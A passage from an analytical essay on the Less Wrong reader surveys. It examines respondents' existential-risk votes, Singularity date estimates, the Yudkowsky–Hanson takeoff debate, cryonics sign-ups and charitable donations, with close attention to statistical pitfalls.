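The 90% threshold is another reason not to treat the vote as a ranking of importance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential risk" for a risk of extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. After the 2012 survey, a commenter explained how this differs from Yvain's question. The survey would count a disaster that killed 95% of people even if the survivors recovered and colonised the galaxy. It wouldn't count one that killed 5% but permanently prevented settlement beyond Earth,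 although Bostrom would call that existential. A hostile AI might leave no survivors, while a pandemic would probably leave some who could rebuild, and the survey gave no extra weight to that difference.

### The date of the Singularity

The median guess for the Singularity was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011 and 2089 in 2013. The published 2012 results include no date. In 2013 the middle half of the answers ran from 2060 to 2150.

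The means are useless because a few people entered absurdly large numbers. In 2009 the mean was the year 9,899, and Yvain blamed one person who had entered 100,000. That answer alone can't explain the mean, because if everyone else had answered around 2100, it would raise the mean that far only in a group of about thirteen people. Either other respondents also gave very late dates or that person actually entered 1,000,000. In 2013 some people filled the whole box with nines, and the mean was about 167 billion. Yvain then removed all dates in the past and all answers with more than four digits, which lowered the mean to 2150 but moved the median by only a year.

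The question was also ambiguous. In 2011 Yvain asked for a year with "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after that year", and told people who didn't expect a Singularity at all to leave the box blank. Suppose a respondent thought it had a 60% chance of ever happening. If the question assumed that it would happen, the answer was the year by which the probability reached 30%. If "after" included "never", the answer was the year by which it reached 50%, which could be much later. On that second reading, people who put the total chance below 50% had no year to give, though one of them wrote 2350.

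Blank answers to the Singularity question came both from people who doubted it would happen and from people who skipped the question. In 2013, 1,195 of the 1,636 respondents gave a year, and about 900 of them gave 2150 or earlier. That is more than half of the whole sample, so the median would be no later than 2150 even if the other 441 respondents all thought the Singularity would never come.

Some respondents in 2011 worried that the question about surviving to 2100 would anchor answers to the Singularity question, which came after it. One reported reading a warning about this, trying desperately to think of other years, and then entering 2100. Yvain changed the order after 104 responses and found no significant difference between the answers before and after. The small difference was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce.

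The t-test is weak evidence against anchoring because it compares means, and a few extremely late dates can hide a real difference between means. The early respondents may also have been keener members, who tended to expect an earlier Singularity whatever the order of the questions. Comparing the medians of two randomly chosen groups would have been much more convincing.

The steady move towards later dates is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The median date moved 22 years later over four years, but long-time readers made up a smaller share of the later samples.

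Respondents also meant different things by the Singularity. In 2009 Yvain asked whether they preferred Yudkowsky's version or Hanson's. Of the 114 who had an opinion, 85 (75%) chose Yudkowsky's and 29 chose Hanson's. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next, and quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the whole economy grow much faster, with many competing groups sharing in the progress and no single project leaving the others behind.

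Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this at length on *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools would improve one another until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something about as important as the invention of brains, and he thought self-improving AI could be that important.

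The disagreement affects how dangerous AI looks. If one system can overtake everyone else, humanity's future may depend on that system's goals, and there may be no chance to correct a mistake. In Hanson's scenario, other people and machines would have more time and power to respond. The three-to-one majority for Yudkowsky is limited evidence for his view, because the voters were early readers of a site he had founded.

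### Why committed members worried more

The reader who devised the strength-of-membership score in 2011 also compared it with these answers. Respondents with stronger ties to the site more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster. They were also more likely to give a date for the Singularity, and their dates were earlier once the reader had cut off the extremes. They thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. All these differences were statistically significant, but the reader did not report their sizes, so they could be small.

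Early arrival may explain these differences. People who came from *Overcoming Bias* had followed the arguments about AI from the start, and perhaps they brought their opinions with them. The reader tested this by dropping time in the community from the score, leaving only karma and reading of the Sequences, and all the differences remained. Longtime members have usually read more and earned more karma, so the test doesn't completely separate the explanations, but early arrival is unlikely to be the main one.

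The 2013 results also count against it. Ozy listed every correlation between numerical answers that was significant at the 0.1% level, and neither time in the community nor karma was listed as correlating with the chance respondents gave of avoiding catastrophe. With more than 1,400 answers to each question, a correlation of even 0.1 would have made the list, so any link between these measures and general pessimism was very weak. The list didn't cover how much of the Sequences respondents had read or which disaster they chose, so committed members could still have been more worried about AI in particular.

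That leaves persuasion and selection. The Sequences may have convinced readers that AI is dangerous, or people who already thought so may have found the essays more interesting and stayed. Some other answers suggest persuasion. Committed members gave higher odds to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, an unusual view that Yudkowsky defends at length. But they gave lower odds to cryonics working, which he also promotes, so they weren't just copying his opinions. Selection could also explain the many-worlds result, since people who find the idea absurd might stop reading.

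Settling this would require following the same people over time. One reader suggested asking respondents what they had changed their minds about after reading the Sequences, mainly to find out how many had lost their religion. The same reader then pointed out that a survey of current readers would miss everyone who read the essays, disagreed and left. Persuasion and selection probably both played a part, but the published figures can't show how much each contributed.

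### How members used the results

The pandemic vote surprised some respondents. One commenter on the 2012 results noted that almost a third of respondents had chosen a natural or engineered pandemic, and wondered whether the site's discussions of risk were "somewhat misallocated". The commenter thought this was almost twice the share of the next disaster, but it was more than twice, at 31% to 14.5% for environmental collapse.

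The vote isn't enough to support the complaint, because people might reasonably spend more time on a less likely danger if it is worse or if fewer others are working on it. But it does show that the site's favourite topic was a poor guide to what its readers expected. When one member later implied that programmers on the site would mostly name AI as the biggest threat, another looked up the respondents who worked with computers and found that only 14.4% had named AI, while 23.7% had named an engineered pandemic. These shares were practically the same as everyone else's.

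Members also cited the figures in arguments about the Singularity Institute. In 2012 commenters linked to *2011 Survey Results* under a long criticism of the institute by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and under a post called "A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI" (friendly AI). One respondent that year jokingly described Less Wrong as a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter", but only about one in seven had named AI as the most likely catastrophe, which suggests that not everyone on the site shared Yudkowsky's fears.

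In June 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a commenter linked to the 2011 survey results in a thread about why Less Wrong hadn't discussed gain-of-function research in 2013 and 2014. In this research, scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. Critics fear that it could cause a pandemic. Lack of concern about engineered pandemics doesn't explain the missing discussion, since 374 respondents to the 2013 survey picked one as the most likely catastrophe, 141 more than picked AI.

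## Did respondents act on their beliefs? Cryonics and donations

On two subjects, cryonics and charity, Yvain asked respondents what they had done as well as what they believed. In 2009, only three had signed up for cryonics. Yvain wrote in *Survey Results* that this surprised him, because support had seemed overwhelming whenever anyone mentioned it. From 2011 on, about 4% of respondents were signed up.

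| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 3 (1.8%) | 47 (4.3%) | 44 (3.7%) | 66 (4.0%) |
| Would like to, but hadn't | no such option | no such option | 25% | 23% |
| Considering it | 60% | 53% | 40% | 39% |
| Rejected it | 31% | 36% | 23% | 25% |
| Mean estimated chance of revival | 22.3% | 21.1% | 18.5% | 22.8% |
| Median estimated chance of revival | 10% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

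Even 2% is far above the worldwide rate. In the 2016 survey, 47 of 2,565 respondents were signed up for cryonics. The Brain Preservation Foundation estimated in *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* that this was about 50,000 times the expected level, since only about 2,500 people had signed up worldwide.

The drop in outright rejection after 2011 may be due only to new answer options. In 2012 Yvain added answers for people who wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it, and for people who lived where cryonics was unavailable. In 2013, 384 people chose one of these answers, almost six for every person who had signed up.

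The estimates differ somewhat from the odds a person would use to decide whether to sign up. The 2014 form, which the foundation quotes in *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, asked about "an average person cryonically frozen today" and told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. A person deciding for themselves would have to lower the figure to allow for a catastrophe. A 25-year-old might also raise it, expecting freezing techniques to improve over the next fifty years.

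### Less credulous, but readier to act?

In a 2014 essay, Yvain disputed the common argument that people trained in rationality must be gullible, since they sign up for cryonics far more often than other people and it probably won't work. He replied that if the training made people gullible, experienced members should believe in cryonics more than newcomers do.

Yvain tested this on the 2013 data by comparing 93 newcomers, who had been in the community for less than six months and had no karma, with 134 experienced members, who had been there for over two years and had more than 1,000 karma. On average, newcomers gave cryonics a 21% chance and experienced members gave it 15%. A gap that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten, which he admitted was weak evidence, but the same definitions had produced averages of 15% for newcomers and 12% for experienced members in 2012.

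However, 13% of experienced members had signed up for cryonics, compared with none of the newcomers. Newcomers were also more likely to reject the idea outright (48%, compared with 25%). Yvain concluded that experienced members were more sceptical about cryonics but also more willing to act on a small chance.

He explained the difference with a badly designed lottery. It sells ten tickets at $1 each and pays a jackpot of $1 million, so each ticket has a 10% chance of winning and an expected profit of $99,999. Goofus and Gallant agree on these odds. Goofus finds the result mathematically curious but buys no tickets, because he thinks only stupid people play lotteries. Gallant takes the result seriously and buys all ten.

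By this reasoning, people should sign up for cryonics if the chance of revival multiplied by its value to them exceeds the cost. At a 21% chance, revival has to be worth about five times the cost, and at 15% about seven times. Someone who hopes for centuries of extra life might value it far more than that, so the difference between the two estimates would hardly affect their decision.

The lottery example makes the choice about cryonics look easier than it is, because Gallant is certain to win if he buys every ticket, while nobody can be certain of being revived. The calculation also depends on how much a person wants to be revived. Yvain conceded that experienced members might dislike death more than newcomers, which would explain the difference in sign-ups even if both groups reasoned the same way. He hadn't signed up himself, and said it was perfectly reasonable not to want to.

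Comparing members with each other also doesn't answer the original charge, because if 21% is much too high, 15% may be too high as well. One commenter pointed out that both groups were far more optimistic than neurobiologists or most people the commenter knew. Newcomers to Less Wrong had already chosen to read a site where people discuss cryonics, so they can't stand in for the general public.

### Were the sceptics the ones signing up?

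Mitchell Porter, another commenter, asked what experienced members who had signed up for cryonics believed, as opposed to those who hadn't. A reader calculated this from the public data, using everyone with at least 1,000 karma who had answered both questions. The 18 who had signed up gave cryonics an average 26.6% chance of working, and the 105 who hadn't gave it 12.1%. Porter argued that Yvain had averaged together sceptical veterans, who lowered the estimate and didn't sign up, and veterans who did sign up and were more optimistic than the average newcomer.

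This refutes the claim that the same people were both more sceptical and readier to act, but it doesn't explain why none of the newcomers had signed up. Their average was 21%, so some of them must have been about as hopeful as the veterans who had. One reader asked for the same breakdown among newcomers, but nobody in the discussion produced it.

Veterans' beliefs were also only loosely tied to their actions. The 29 who wanted to sign up for cryonics but hadn't done so gave it a higher chance of working than the 18 who had signed up. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* found the same order ten years later, in the 2023 survey.

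| Estimated chance of revival | 2011, all respondents (mean) | 2013, at least 1,000 karma (mean) | 2013, at least 1,000 karma (median) | 2023, all respondents (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 21% | 27% | 21.5% | 17.5% |
| Would like to, but hadn't | no such option | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| Considering it | 27% | 7% | 5% | 10% |
| Rejected it | 14% | 0.8% | 1% | 5% |

In the 2011 survey, 8% of respondents who had signed up for cryonics put the chance of revival above 50%, compared with 18% of those considering it. These figures come from the reader who devised the strength-of-membership score. Perhaps people who sign up read more about cryonics and lose some of their enthusiasm. One commenter suggested that procrastinators exaggerate the odds to get themselves to sign up.

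The 2016 survey fits Porter's account. People who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave higher estimates than the rest. The Brain Preservation Foundation said this contradicted an earlier, counterintuitive finding. The result doesn't contradict Yvain's averages, because he compared veterans with newcomers and the foundation compared people by their interest in cryonics.

### Other explanations for the sign-ups

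The simplest explanation for the newcomers is lack of time. They had been in the community for an average of 1.3 months, which is hardly long enough to hear a serious case for cryonics for the first time and complete the paperwork.

Several readers suggested age and money as explanations. Young people have less money and less reason to hurry, and in 2013 younger respondents were slightly more hopeful about cryonics (a correlation of −0.15 between age and estimate). If the newcomers were younger, that could explain both parts of Yvain's pattern. But committed members in 2011 were no older than casual ones, and Yvain didn't publish the ages of his two groups. Income looks like a weaker explanation, since people with higher incomes were slightly less interested in cryonics in 2016, though it could still affect which interested people sign up.

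Social acceptance seems a more promising explanation. One commenter proposed that experienced members, like newcomers, were doing what everyone around them did, but had different people around them. A veteran who went to meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area might know several people who had signed up for cryonics, while a new reader might know none. People who were open to strange ideas may also have been more likely to stay on the site. Both explanations could be true even if Less Wrong hadn't taught anybody to reason better.

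The surveys don't clearly show that experience lowered belief in cryonics. In 2009 long-standing members were more likely to believe in it, and Yvain suggested that sceptical newcomers read the old posts on the subject. He found the opposite in 2011, with veterans less likely to believe, but warned that this could be a fluke. In 2012 he looked for the effect again, measuring experience by time in the community, and didn't find it. In his essay he did find it in both 2012 and 2013, by comparing the least and most experienced members, but many of the same veterans probably answered both surveys, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

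Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime member, tried to answer the question in *LessWrong and cryonics* by pooling the surveys from 2009 to 2014. He dropped people who said they had answered before, which left 3,920 responses, about 2,500 of which included karma, an estimated chance of revival and a sign-up status. The correlations had the signs Yvain expected, but the two involving karma were close to zero, at +0.06 with willingness to sign up and −0.04 with the estimated chance of revival. The estimate and willingness to sign up correlated at +0.27, so belief accounted for about 7% of the variation in willingness.

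Karma is a poor variable for this purpose, because half of the people who reported it had none and one had 15,000. When Gwern plotted it on a logarithmic scale, the estimates seemed to converge on about 12% as karma rose. He took this as evidence against Porter's account, which depends on a split between optimists and pessimists among people with high karma. The narrowing may be partly an illusion, since fewer people had high karma and a smaller group usually includes fewer extreme answers. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 figures, in which veterans' averages ranged from under 1% to 32% depending on their status.

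Gwern then planned to compare two models. In one, karma could affect sign-up only by changing people's estimates, and in the other it could also affect sign-up directly, as Yvain's explanation requires. He wrote the code but did not finish the analysis or reach a conclusion.

Yvain's finding spread more widely than the objections to it. A comment under the essay says that Yvain no longer endorses it, but he also used the 2012 figures on his own blog as Scott Alexander. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the economist Steven Landsburg repeated the figures from that blog in *Goofus, Gallant and the Law*, a post on his blog The Big Questions. Landsburg contrasted active members, who gave cryonics a 12% chance of working, with "a control group with no interest in the subject", who gave it 15%. This control group was in fact new readers of the same site, and in 2013 about half of such readers hadn't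 ruled cryonics out.

Landsburg's point was about the pandemic. When the chance of one seemed to be about 10%, Goofus dismissed it as small, while Gallant would have weighed the drawbacks of quarantine and social distancing against the catastrophe they might prevent. That is sound advice about small risks of large losses, but it doesn't depend on the survey.

### Who gave money?

Yvain asked in 2013 whether respondents were effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time. About 29% said yes. The 412 of them who reported their donations gave an average of $2,503 to charity and 3.5% of their income, compared with $523 and 1% for 853 others. Effective altruists were only slightly more likely to have given blood (51% vs. 47%) or to cooperate in the survey's prize game (73% vs. 70%), and chance could explain both differences.

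Effective altruists gave an average of $800 to MIRI or CFAR, and other respondents gave an average of $53. At least three quarters of all those who answered had given the two organisations nothing. A few people gave much of the money. The standard deviation of the gifts was $4,205, which is possible only if at least one person gave more than $50,000.

Far more respondents feared a pandemic than feared AI, but donations to other organisations working on existential risk averaged only $6. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since four in ten respondents were students and some may not have known of a good charity to support.

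The 2013 write-up miscounts the respondents who donated nothing. It lists 450 among the 1,265 who reported their donations, but 602 among the 947 who reported both donations and income. The second group is part of the first, so it can't contain more non-donors. Yvain probably meant that 602 of the 947 had donated, which would leave 345 non-donors, or 36%, the same share as in the larger group.

A critic who wrote on Tumblr as su3su2u1 used the survey to accuse effective altruists of hypocrisy. *Portrait of EAs I know* describes people who spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the best way to donate and then gave $200. Asked how many people this was based on, su3su2u1 admitted it was just a few, but added that the median effective altruist in the Less Wrong survey had given nothing. The published 2013 results include no such median, and su3su2u1 may have misread the figure of zero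 for gifts to MIRI and CFAR.

The organiser of a student group replied that many of its members were in debt and skipping meals, and that people who couldn't afford to give were still welcome and useful. Yvain offered himself as an example. As a medical student, he had written a lot about effective altruism but given almost nothing. Since he began earning a salary two years earlier, he had given 10% of it, about $5,000 a year, and he hoped to reach $25,000 or more once he qualified.

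Gwern checked the charge in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, and his results show that su3su2u1's figure was wrong. He combined the two surveys that had asked about effective altruism, removing people from the second who had already answered an earlier one. The median effective altruist had given $100 and the median for everyone else was $42.50, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

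Gwern also tested whether effective altruists gave more than other people of the same age and income. In his simplest model they gave roughly three and a half times as much, but that estimate rests on only 347 people, because the model included a question that the 2013 survey hadn't asked. They also gave more in a model that included the incomplete answers. Donations rose by about 9% with each year of age, which supports Yvain's defence that many effective altruists were too young to give much.

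None of this shows that effective altruism made people more generous, since generous people may be more likely to adopt the label. Gwern was also unsure that the difference would last, because the surveys included hardly any older effective altruists. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20, but would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway, the movement has achieved little.

Some readers thought he had answered the wrong question. Gwern held that total donations were what mattered by the movement's own standards. One reader objected that if 99 effective altruists gave nothing and one gave $1 million, the total would be impressive but most of them could still be hypocrites. That reader would judge hypocrisy by how many gave nothing and what share of their income the others gave. The student organiser thought most people with a stable income should give 10%. In 2013, only 55 of the 947 respondents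 who reported both income and donations had given that much.
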